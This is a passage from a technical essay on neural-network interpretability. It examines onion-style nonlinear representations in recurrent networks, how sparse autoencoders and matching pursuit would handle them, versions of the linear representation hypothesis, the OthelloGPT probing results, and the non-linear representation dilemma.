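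The contrast between the two columns is the best evidence in the study, because the networks have the same size, task and architecture and differ only in feedback. With feedback, the subspace interventions fail, as do the two probes that read everything at once. Without it, a linear probe reads most sequences, the bigram intervention works and the onion intervention mostly does not. The difference is sharper at size 128, where the unigram intervention scores 1% in networks with feedback and 100% in networks without. These results also answer the objection that the subspace search might be too weak to find small subspaces, because it finds them in small networks that have them.

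The onion probe's score is much less informative. The probe works almost as well on the networks without feedback as on the others, so a high score does not show that a network uses an onion code. The probe includes a two-layer classifier and may be flexible enough to decode several kinds of representation.

The probes in Csordás and colleagues' paper show that a shallow decoder does not learn to decode an onion representation without feedback. The paper goes further than these results when it describes such decoding as impossible. The onion probe starts from $h_L$ and feeds back only its own predicted tokens, so all the information is in the state. A feedforward network with enough layers could carry out the same nine rounds of classifying and subtracting in a single pass.

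### Why the small networks use it

The researchers explain the onion code as a way to use fewer directions. A network with separate subspaces has to distinguish every combination of token and position, whereas an onion code needs only one direction for each of the 30 tokens. They give the number of combinations as 300, although 30 tokens in nine positions make 270. Both figures are far above 64, the most perpendicular directions that 64 dimensions can hold.

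However, a network does not need perpendicular directions to separate 270 combinations. Thirty tokens could sit at equal distances around a circle, and each would still give the highest reading along its own direction. Nine positions would then need only 18 dimensions, if the network could tolerate narrow margins between neighbouring tokens. The GRUs without feedback show that 64 dimensions are enough, since they repeat nearly every sequence and a linear probe can read most of their states.

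A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot be the full explanation. The network must also use its tokens in a fixed order and receive each token back as input after producing it. An onion code is then simple to implement, and small networks seem to learn it more easily than subspaces. At size 48, networks without feedback do poorly, but those with feedback still repeat 95% of sequences.

### How far the result reaches

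An onion code gives access to one token at a time. To read the fourth token, the network must first remove the other three, and an error in removing one can corrupt all the tokens read after it. Csordás and colleagues accept that the code suits sequences that a network needs in forward or reverse order but could not serve as a general memory. Most of what a language model represents is not such a sequence. For example, a later layer may need to detect that the text is in French regardless of what else the activation contains.

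They also consider the objection that only small networks learned the code. They reply that large language models represent an enormous number of features in comparatively few dimensions and may face the same pressure to compress. But the GRUs without feedback also faced that pressure, at the same size and on the same task, and they used subspaces. If onion codes exist in language models, they are more likely to occur where a model has to store an ordered list and output it one item at a time.

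The onion intervention works on 94% of sequences in the large GRUs, of size 1,024, even though these networks have a subspace for each position. The researchers attribute this to the gates, which start open and close in order in every network. Because the intervention has a separate decay rate for each channel, it can imitate gates that close at different times. So a successful onion intervention is not enough to show that a network uses an onion code unless a search for subspaces has also failed, as it had at sizes 48 and 64.

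### Other architectures

Csordás and colleagues suspected that LSTMs would learn the same code, and thought that transformers and state-space models might, but they tested none of these, and no later study seems to have either. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite the onion result, which Geiger co-authored, and add that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. In September 2026, the survey by Lee and colleagues still listed GRUs as the only models with an onion representation.

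*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says Csordás and colleagues found onion-like codes in "reduced-scale LLMs" as well as in recurrent networks. This appears to be a mistake, because their study contains no language models.

Recurrent networks can also store a sequence in other ways. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025) studied networks that reproduce their input after a fixed delay. In a linear network, each step multiplies the whole state by the same matrix. With two dimensions, the best arrangement is a spiral in which every input shrinks and turns as it ages, so both its size and its direction show how old it is. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up that counted how many features such a two-dimensional state could maintain at once. The number fell from five with no delay to three, two and then one as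 the delay grew. The networks tended either to keep a feature for the whole delay or to drop it. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) trained recurrent networks to hold a sequence in working memory and found that their states lay on a curved torus. None of these experiments tested for an onion code, and Sharma's networks lack the feedback needed to peel one.

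State-space models are the most natural place to look next, because they also carry a recurrent state. The best known is Mamba. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) unrolls the state of its successor, Mamba-2, into a sum over all earlier inputs:

$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{u=j+1}^{t} \bar A_u\Big)\, x_j\,(\Delta_j b_j)^\top, \qquad \bar A_u = e^{-\Delta_u A}$$

The step size $\Delta_j$ sets how strongly input $x_j$ enters the state, and the decay factors $\bar A_u$, which lie between 0 and 1, shrink it afterwards. If the step size is the same for every token, an input's scale falls exponentially with its age. If the decay factor is also below 0.5, the scales meet the toy model's condition in reverse order, with the newest token largest. However, the vector $b_j$ also depends on the input and could place different tokens in different parts of the state.

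To give the oldest token the largest magnitude, as the small GRUs do, Mamba would have to reduce its step size over the sequence. A GRU's gate can do this because it depends on the previous state. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains that Mamba's step size depends only on the current token's representation. In the first layer, that representation presumably contains little information about position, but in later layers it may include positional information computed by earlier ones.

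*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined trained Mamba states on a task in which the model reads key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. A linear projection of the state onto the vocabulary approximately recovered the stored pairs, although the state had looked uninterpretable at first. This result provides little evidence about onion codes, which would be a poor choice for a task where the model may need to recall any pair.

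Transformers have less need of an onion code because attention lets them look back at each earlier token separately, so they can copy a sequence without first compressing it into one vector. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) analyses in theory how transformers could copy sequences with repeated tokens. In its analysis, information about position can reach the output either by determining how much attention each earlier token gets or by transforming the vectors that attention passes on. A transformer could in principle build an onion code by scaling those vectors by position, but nobody appears to have found one that does.

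## Would a sparse autoencoder detect an onion representation?

If a language model used an onion representation, researchers would probably first examine its activations with an SAE. In the toy model, an SAE could reconstruct every state perfectly and still have no latent for any position, because the code is only partly linear.

### In what sense is the code nonlinear?

Csordás and colleagues argue that the onion code falls outside the LRH for two reasons. First, a token has the same direction wherever it occurs, so its position has no direction of its own. Second, all positions share one subspace, so any direction cuts through several layers of the onion. Lee and colleagues list the code among the counterexamples to the strong LRH and identify token position as the feature that is not a direction.

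However, the toy model's state is a sum. Let $f_{v,j}$ be 1 if token $v$ is at position $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $e_v$ be the token's vector. Then

$$h = \sum_{v,\,j} f_{v,j}\;0.4^{\,j-1}\,e_v$$

Each feature has a fixed vector, and the state is the sum of these vectors weighted by the features' values. This meets Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation, which does not require different features to have different directions. It also fits the description in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a weighted sum of associated vectors. Vompa argues that a linear code with a nonlinear decoder is consistent with the LRH, and the toy model has such a code.

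What the code lacks is linear accessibility. The vector for c at position 1 is 2.5 times the vector for c at position 2. A linear probe that gives 1 for c at position 2 must therefore give 2.5 for position 1 and 0.4 for position 3. An offset can shift these readings but not reorder them, so no threshold picks out position 2 alone. Extra dimensions do not help either, as long as each token keeps a single direction. For sequences of nine random tokens, the best linear estimate of $f_{v,j}$ has

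$$R^2 = \frac{0.16^{\,j-1}}{1 + 0.16 + 0.16^2 + \dots + 0.16^8}$$

which is 84% for the first position, 13% for the second, 2% for the third and 0.3% for the fourth.

The toy model breaks only one of the two conditions for linearity that Olah proposed in the note for Anthropic. It combines features by addition, as the formula shows, but it does not represent a feature's intensity by scaling, because a longer vector along c's direction can mean that c came earlier rather than that there is more of it.

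Even this depends on what counts as a feature. The total weight of c in the state, which is 0.56 for the sequence (a, c, c, d), is also a property of the input, and it behaves much better:

| Property | Token at a given position | Total weight of a token |
|---|---|---|
| The state is a sum of one vector per feature | Yes | Yes |
| Each feature has its own direction | No, 270 pairs share 30 directions | Yes |
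| A linear map can read the feature | Only roughly, and only for position 1 | Yes |
| A longer vector means more of the same | No | Yes, if "earlier" counts as more |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature definition and dataset. They also describe three versions of the LRH from work by Park and others: all changes to a concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can modify it. Park and colleagues unified the three for the last layer of a language model, but in the toy model only the first and third hold. Replacing d with c at position 2 changes the state by $0.4\,(e_c - e_d)$, whatever the other tokens are. These changes share a line, and adding that vector makes the replacement, but no linear probe can measure the result.

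The toy model's output layer picks the token with the largest total weight. The interventions on GRUs show that, in these networks, the token at each position can also change independently of the others. The strong LRH therefore fails here if the token at each position is a feature, even though the total weights are directions.

### Thirty latents and no error

Give an SAE one latent for each of the 30 tokens. Grouping the sum by token gives

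$$h = \sum_v c_v\,e_v, \qquad c_v = \sum_j 0.4^{\,j-1} f_{v,j}$$

If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, an encoder that reads along the same directions recovers every $c_v$ exactly. If they are only linearly independent, slightly different reading directions do the same. The proof that no single-pass encoder can recover every code does not apply, because it assumes more features than dimensions. On sequences of one to nine random tokens, an average of 4.6 latents would be active. For example:

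| Sequence | Latent a | Latent b | Latent c | Latent d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, a, b, d) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.064 |
| (a, c, b, d) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| (a, b, c, d) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| (a, c, c, d) | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.064 |

The reconstruction error is zero, so its linear and nonlinear parts are zero too, even though the strong LRH fails. The coefficients encode the positions. Because 0.4 is less than one half, every set of positions gives a different total, and a total of 0.56 occurs only when c is at positions 2 and 3. But nobody would find a latent for position. The c latent is active exactly when the sequence contains c, so the label "contains c" would get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether the latent is active.

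Most SAEs could not represent position 2 with a single latent, even if they had many more latents. Such a latent would have to be active when c's coefficient is 0.4 and inactive when it is 0.16 or 1, whereas an ordinary latent is active at every value above some threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) finds that SAEs that assume linear separability struggle with concepts that are not linearly separable, and proposes SpaDE, an SAE whose latents can respond to regions of more flexible shape. Even SpaDE would not reconstruct more accurately by learning positions here, because the token latents already leave no error.

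A TopK SAE with a small k would drop the tokens that appear last in the sequence, because it keeps only the largest coefficients. The resulting error would consist of ordinary token directions, so it would not point to an onion representation. The error would also be tiny, because the last six of nine tokens together account for only 0.4% of the state's variance. An SAE that explained 99.5% of the variance could therefore lose two thirds of the sequence.

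Small errors in the coefficients matter for the same reason. A decoder can tell whether c is at a given position only if the error in c's coefficient is within one sixth of that position's scale. This tolerance is 0.17 for the first position, 0.011 for the fourth and 0.0001 for the ninth.

Csordás and colleagues make their own comparison with SAEs. They use their onion probe to turn a state into a list of token vectors plus whatever remains of the state, and they turn the list back into a state with a weighted sum. The probe is 98% accurate, so they expect some reconstruction loss, as with an SAE. There should be none. If the probe guesses a token vector $\hat e_j$ for each position and $s_j$ is that position's scale, then

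$$\Big(h - \sum_j s_j\,\hat e_j\Big) + \sum_j s_j\,\hat e_j = h$$

whether the guesses are right or wrong. (The printed formula leaves the first token out of the first sum, which appears to be a slip.) A wrong token changes the remainder and leaves the reconstruction perfect.

### When the scale differs by channel

In the trained GRUs, unlike in the toy model, a token's direction may shift with its position. In the earlier example, where two channels had different decay rates, the direction turned by 31 degrees between positions 1 and 3. A latent pointing along the position-1 direction would miss 26% of the token's squared length at position 3.

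A second latent for the token would remove this error, because each group of channels with the same decay rate needs only one direction per token. If the contributions add, a dictionary with one vector for each of the 270 combinations of token and position is always enough. But a network of size 64 has room for only two independent directions per token. With more decay rates, the directions would overlap, and the usual difficulties of superposition would apply to the SAE.

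Differences between channels also make the code less like an onion. With two decay rates, a linear map has two numbers per token and can separate the positions somewhat better. In the extreme case, each group of channels holds a single position, as in the largest GRUs. So the variation that would cause errors in a token-by-token SAE also brings the code closer to what the LRH describes.

A different kind of error could arise if the tokens' contributions to the state do not simply add together. What a GRU writes to its state at each step depends on the previous state, so the state need not be an exact sum. The success of the onion intervention does not show how much of the state's variance a sum of scaled token vectors explains. No published study appears to have trained an SAE on these networks.

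### Matching pursuit

A natural idea is to use an SAE that removes one component at a time, as the onion decoder does. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built such an SAE and cite the onion code as part of their motivation. Their MP-SAE replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s:

1. Start with the activation minus a fixed offset, and call it the residual.
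2. Take the dot product of the residual with each latent's direction, and choose the latent with the largest one.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's coefficient, and subtract the same multiple of its direction from the residual.
4. Return to step 2, up to a set number of times.

Each subtraction leaves a residual perpendicular to the direction just used, so the error can never grow. The three directions at 120 degrees show the benefit. When the first two features were both present, an ordinary encoder gave each latent 0.5 instead of 1 and missed 25% of the squared length. Matching pursuit gets closer with every step:

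| Step | Latent chosen | Amount added | Coefficients so far | Squared length still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.875, 0.75 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.875, 0.9375 | 1.2% |

Each step applies a linear map to the residual, but the residual depends on which latents the earlier steps chose, so the whole procedure is a nonlinear function of the activation. It can therefore recover features that no single linear map can. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes that dark matter consists of such features, and notes that the activation could still be a linear mixture of them. However, the positions in the toy onion are not linearly accessible, yet an SAE leaves no error, so features of this kind do not always produce dark matter.

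MP-SAE would not find the positions either. From the state $a + 0.56c + 0.064d$, it removes a, then all 0.56 of c, then d, which merges the two copies of c. When the token vectors are perpendicular, an ordinary encoder gives the same coefficients in one pass. MP-SAE does choose latents in the order that tokens first appear, but that order is a, c, d for both (a, c, c, d) and (a, c, d, c). Only the coefficients differ, with 0.56 for c and 0.064 for d in the first sequence, and 0.464 and 0.16 in the second. The onion decoder keeps the copies separate because it subtracts a preset amount at each step, not the whole projection.

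The researchers did not test MP-SAE on recurrent networks. Their synthetic test used 20 concepts in a hierarchy, where nine child concepts could be active only when their parents were. Ordinary SAEs tended to merge a parent into its children's latents. When the similarity between siblings was 0 or 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the directions and coefficients exactly. It did worse at higher similarities.

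They describe hierarchies like this as outside the scope of the LRH, but they generated every data point as a sum of scaled vectors. With a similarity of zero, all 20 vectors were perpendicular, and a linear map could have read every concept. The ordinary SAEs probably failed because merging a parent with a child uses one fewer active latent. These SAEs were limited to an average of 1.36 active latents, whereas MP-SAE had no such target and could keep adding latents until little of the data point remained to be reconstructed. The test is therefore better evidence about the pressure for sparsity than about nonlinear features.

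On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. The researchers call this indirect evidence that MP-SAE finds some of the hidden features. This evidence is weak because matching-pursuit SAEs can explain more variance while recovering features less well, as they did on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. In a preliminary test on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories, MP-SAE's reconstruction error kept falling as it used more latents than in training, while a TopK SAE's error rose.

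On the larger language model Qwen3-4B, MP-SAE and TopK SAEs both explained nearly all of the variance, but Vompa found that replacing the activations with MP-SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.041, compared with 0.100 for TopK. Vompa's explanation is that greedy subtraction works well when coefficients decay strongly, meaning that each is at most a fixed fraction of the next larger one. The toy onion meets this condition with a fraction of two thirds, but many codes that are not onions also meet it. Vompa attributes the pattern in language models to extreme outlier activations.

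A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found that in MP-SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, the latents chosen in early steps had large coefficients and resembled whole digits, while later ones had smaller coefficients and resembled pen strokes. But in these MP-SAEs the size of a coefficient correlates with which latent is active, whereas in an onion code the same latent represents different things at different coefficient sizes.

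### Does a latent's strength carry separate information?

Detecting an onion code in a language model would require examining how strongly latents are active as well as when. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues more generally that fully explaining a feature requires knowing when it is active and either explaining its strength or showing that the strength does not matter. The researchers tested whether strength mattered in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. They replaced the value at every node with the average of either its high values or its low values, then measured the loss on a task. Models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this better, even though their circuits were larger.

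Such a test would expose an onion code. In the toy model, reducing each coefficient to two levels would erase most of the information about order, and the network would start to repeat sequences incorrectly. But a loss of accuracy would not by itself identify an onion, because it would also occur if strength only measured intensity, such as how positive a review is.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs whose latents can only be 0 or 1. Reconstruction error rose, so the strengths of ordinary latents help to rebuild activations. The binary latents were much easier to interpret. The researchers think this is because uninterpretable information could no longer be "smuggled in" through a latent's strength. However, binarising produced more uninterpretable latents that were active very often, and ordinary SAEs had slightly better interpretability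 scores once the scores were adjusted for how often latents were active.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in reconstruction loss between its binary latents and the baselines. This does not show that strength carries no information, because a binary SAE can move that information into additional latents. Suppose c occurs once, in one of the first three positions of the toy model, and three binary latents along its direction have these thresholds and lengths:

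| Threshold | Length | Active when c is at | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | Position 1, 2 or 3 | c is in the first three positions |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | Position 1 or 2 | c is in the first two positions |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Position 1 | c is first |

The lengths of the active latents add up to 0.16, 0.4 or 1, so the reconstruction is exact. A binary SAE could therefore represent position with its own latents, whereas an ordinary SAE would leave it implicit in a coefficient. This would take more active latents, and repeated tokens would need more levels.

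Quirke and colleagues also observe that many ordinary latents are interpretable only when they are strongly active. Interference might explain this, because overlapping directions give weak readings for features that are absent. That is a simpler explanation than an onion representation, in which a weak activation would mean something different from a strong one. The clearest example so far of meaningful strength in a language model is probably Gupta and colleagues' finding that a weekday's vector becomes shorter when the prompt leaves the day uncertain. This is intensity in Olah's sense, because the shorter vector still represents the same day, but more weakly. No study appears to have found a language-model latent that represents different things at different strengths.

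## Which versions of the linear representation hypothesis do these results touch?

The onion result refutes the strong form of the LRH if the token at each position counts as a feature. SAE error has not refuted any form. The versions in use differ in how much they claim, and therefore in what would show them to be wrong:

| Version | What would refute it | Can SAE error do so? | Does the onion result do so? |
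|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: every feature is a direction | One feature that is not | Not alone, because an error does not identify a feature | Yes, if the token at each position is a feature |
| Weak: some features are directions | Proof that no feature in any network is one | No | No |
| Sparse sum: an activation is nearly a sum of a few directions from a dictionary | Proof that every dictionary of a stated size leaves too much error | Not by itself, because a better dictionary may exist | No, the toy model's state is an exact sum |
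| Local: a linear map can read one named feature in one model, layer and dataset | A best linear map that is still too inaccurate | No, because it measures reconstruction | Yes, for most positions |

### Every feature or some features

Csordás and colleagues trained ten GRUs of sizes 48 and 64 on a single artificial task. That is narrow evidence, but a claim about all features in all neural networks has to cover GRUs too, so one exception there is enough to refute it.

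We can't estimate from the same ten networks how common such codes are in language models. That would require a random sample of a model's features. If 300 features drawn at random all turned out to be directions, we could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the model's features were anything else. But nobody has a list of features to draw from. Csordás and colleagues also point out that interpretability research is converging on methods that can find only linear solutions, which makes the known examples a biased sample.

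A defender of the strong form can limit it to pretrained language models, or to the "vast majority" of features, as Smith's wording allows. Both narrower claims are consistent with the onion result. Csordás and colleagues' practical advice to look for exceptions with other methods also still makes sense, since it requires only that exceptions be possible.

The weak form requires only that some features be directions, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues imagine its defender replying, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Read literally, it is true if a network demonstrably uses even one direction. But it doesn't justify applying a linear method to a different feature. When Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the LRH, the longest list was of papers that assume it to justify their methods, including the dark matter study by Engels, Smith and Tegmark.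 If the LRH fails in a particular case, the measurements in such papers still stand, but the reason for choosing linear tools becomes weaker.

### The sum behind an SAE

Prieto and colleagues state the LRH relative to a given list of properties. It holds if the properties' scaled directions add up to approximately the activation. Once the list is fixed, this is easy to test by regressing the activation on the properties and measuring how much is left over.

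An SAE learns its own directions and computes their values, so its error shows only how well one trained dictionary and encoder did. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an FVU of 0.311 shows that a dictionary of that size can reach 0.311, but it doesn't rule out another dictionary reaching 0.2. SAEs left about 30% of the variance unexplained on the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, even though every vector was an exact sum of directions.

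To refute the sparse-sum assumption, researchers would have to show that every dictionary of a given width, at a given L0, leaves more than a stated amount of reconstruction error. Scaling curves suggest where such a limit might lie, but they cover only the SAEs that people have trained. The assumption also needs to specify how much error it tolerates, because otherwise a defender can accept any amount as noise.

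### One feature at a time

Lee and colleagues propose replacing these general claims with a local one about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Researchers would also have to separate two questions that they often mix: whether a linear map can read the feature from the activation (formation), and whether the rest of the network relies on that representation (use).

Let $x(t)$ be the activation for a text $t$, and $y(t)$ the feature's value. The feature meets the formation condition if there is a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$ such that

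$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(A\,x(t) + c,\; y(t)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $\ell$ measures the size of a mistake and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The network uses the representation if an intervention on it changes the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

The formation claim is much easier to refute than the sparse-sum assumption. With squared error, ordinary regression finds the best linear map directly, so given enough data, a bad score means that no linear map works. An SAE may reconstruct poorly only because its training went badly, even if the sparse-sum assumption is true.

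In the toy onion, how well a token meets the definition depends on the choice of $\ell$. The first token always has the largest total weight, so a linear map that picks the token with the largest reading is always right. If $\ell$ counts wrong guesses, the first token passes with a tolerance of zero. If $\ell$ is squared error, the first token reaches an $R^2$ of only 84%, and the fourth token fails almost completely. So the local claim can hold for one position and fail for another in the same network state.

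Lee and colleagues define use only for features that pass the formation test, so their definition has no category for a feature that the network uses and a vector can edit, but that no linear map can read. The fourth token in the toy onion is such a feature. It fails the test, yet adding a fixed vector to the state replaces it, and the network then outputs the new token.

SAE error has little bearing on formation, because the decoder relies on additivity, whereas the formation test concerns linear accessibility. One can force a connection by choosing the reconstruction error itself as $y(t)$. The regression that Engels and colleagues ran on the error vector then becomes a formation test, and its low scores refute the claim that a linear map can recover the error. But the error depends on the SAE as well as the network, so the low scores do not show that any feature the network represents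 fails the test.

Naming the layer and feature prevents a common overgeneralization, because success with one feature at one layer is weak support for assuming linearity elsewhere. According to Lee and colleagues, the main theoretical arguments for linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, while probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers. They also cite Merullo and others, who found that a linear map from countries to their capitals worked well but one from companies to their chief executives did not. The difference tracked how often the pairs appeared together in the training data.

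### The Othello warning

A failed formation test can also mislead if the researcher looked for the wrong feature. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that had learned to predict legal Othello moves from earlier moves, without being given any description of the board. They trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and small neural networks did well, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code.

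Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network but relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, the change described at the start. The full results show how much it mattered:

| Probe | Lowest of the eight layers | Highest of the eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
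| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A short calculation explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the piece, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

$$\text{colour} = m\,p$$

If $m$ and $p$ are independent and each takes both signs equally often, this product is uncorrelated with either, so no linear combination of them can predict it. A neural network can multiply them, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

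The 75% ceiling fits this explanation. On average over a full game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece at random would be right on about 73% of squares.

Whether the network represents black pieces linearly also depends on the dataset. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same property, so a linear probe trained only on those turns should detect black pieces almost perfectly. The linearity claim would then be true for that half of the data but false for the full dataset.

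*Emergent World Representations* also reported successful interventions, which used the nonlinear probe to edit the activation step by step until it encoded a different board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. After these edits, the network made an average of 0.10 mistakes about which moves were legal on the edited board across 1,000 test positions, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Since both methods work, a successful nonlinear intervention does not show that the representation is nonlinear. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is better evidence for the "mine" and "yours" labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same linear accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and points out that the rules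 for legal moves depend only on which pieces are one's own.

Nanda and colleagues do not conclude that a linear description always exists, or that there is always one correct list of features. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law uses squared distance, which favours the second description, but both describe the same neuron.

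The onion result also leaves open whether some other list of features has subspaces. Csordás and colleagues tried two lists on the small GRUs, single positions and neighbouring pairs, and found subspaces for neither. Anyone proposing a third list would have to explain why the networks' output changes one token at a time when researchers edit the state by position. The total weight of each token does not explain this by itself.

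### The opposite warning

Researchers could respond to Othello by allowing nonlinear maps from the start, so that they don't miss a feature by testing only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 what goes wrong if there is no limit on those maps. They considered interchange interventions like those on the GRUs, but with any invertible function in place of the rotation that supplied the new coordinates. If the function can be anything, the researchers prove that any algorithm for a task matches any network, given five assumptions:

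1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the second assumption means that the input can be determined from the hidden state. A flexible enough function can therefore compute any variable in the algorithm and store it in a separate coordinate, whether or not the network computes that variable. When the researcher swaps the coordinate, the third assumption guarantees that some hidden state produces the output the algorithm requires, and the inverse function can map the new coordinates to that state. The function itself then carries out the algorithm, like a lookup table.

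The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a model's final layer may be unable to produce some outputs, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers may miss nonlinear features if they allow only linear maps, but a match is meaningless if they allow every map.

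The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. One task was to name the recipient after reading that two people found something and one of them gave it to someone. The researchers matched Pythia language models to an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the interventions were 100% accurate even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured the LRH but could not find a formal argument for this view.

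### Replies to the dilemma

One reply, from the same paper, is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. The learned map failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in training. A map that has captured how a model tracks names in general should also work on names it was not trained on. Ordinary held-out data did not reveal this failure, because the map did well on new sentences with familiar names.

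Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary objects implement almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept a similar conclusion for networks. In their view, a match under an arbitrary map is an implementation in a minimal sense, since it gives a researcher control over the network, but it need not explain anything.

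Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what a system does in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces are the same, and can then judge whether both pairs have the same relation. If we explain this by a general algorithm for comparing relations, we expect the child to manage with arrows as well, but we would have no reason to expect this if we explained it by an arbitrary map tuned to shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues think this requirement partly justifies preferring linear maps, but they expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

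A more recent result makes it harder to rely on linearity. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature that no competent language model should have, in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. They found it in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. One direction in the activations separated masculine from feminine subjects, and another controlled whether the verb was plural. The map linked the two, so copying the "gender" of another sentence changed the verb. They prove that such a linear map exists whenever a network has two directions of this kind and the groups of activations are far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone is enough.

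Their other example is closer to what an interpretability researcher might publish. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a hypothesis from a benchmark is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This suggests that the model barely needed the supposed carry variable, so the map's success may not show that the model stores the carry in a form too complicated for a rotation. The deletion test isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

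### What would make "nonlinear feature" testable

Together, these proposals set a fairly demanding standard. Following Lee and colleagues, a researcher would specify the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerance before testing, then show that the best linear map does not meet the tolerance. The Othello results are a reason to also try other plausible definitions of the feature, especially ones that suit the task better than they suit a human observer.

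The nonlinear map then needs a limit on its flexibility. Lee and colleagues review several ways to set one from work on probing: training the same probe on a control task, reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, or measuring how much training data the probe needs. For interventions, a natural control is to fit the same map to a network with random weights. If it works as well there, its success probably comes from the map's flexibility rather than from anything the network learned. The map should also succeed on names, numbers or other values that were not used to fit it.

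A successful intervention is not enough to show that a model uses a feature. In the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues suggest two further tests: deleting the supposed feature to see whether performance falls, and checking whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. In Pythia-1B, the two directions were close together for ordinary subject-verb agreement but at right angles for the false feature. The second test would need adapting for nonlinear features, which have no single direction.

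The onion result meets much of this standard. Csordás and colleagues named the feature, tested linear alternatives first, and used an intervention with few parameters. The intervention was much less effective on equally large networks trained without feedback, so it does not work on just any network. The result has not been tested on unseen values. Since the hypothesis is that magnitude decays exponentially with position, one could fit the decay on the first six positions and check whether it predicts the magnitudes at the last three.

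The nonlinear error of an SAE does not meet even the first requirement, because it is an amount of variance, not a named property of the input. To use it as evidence of a nonlinear feature, a researcher would have to find a property encoded in the error and then apply the same tests to that property.
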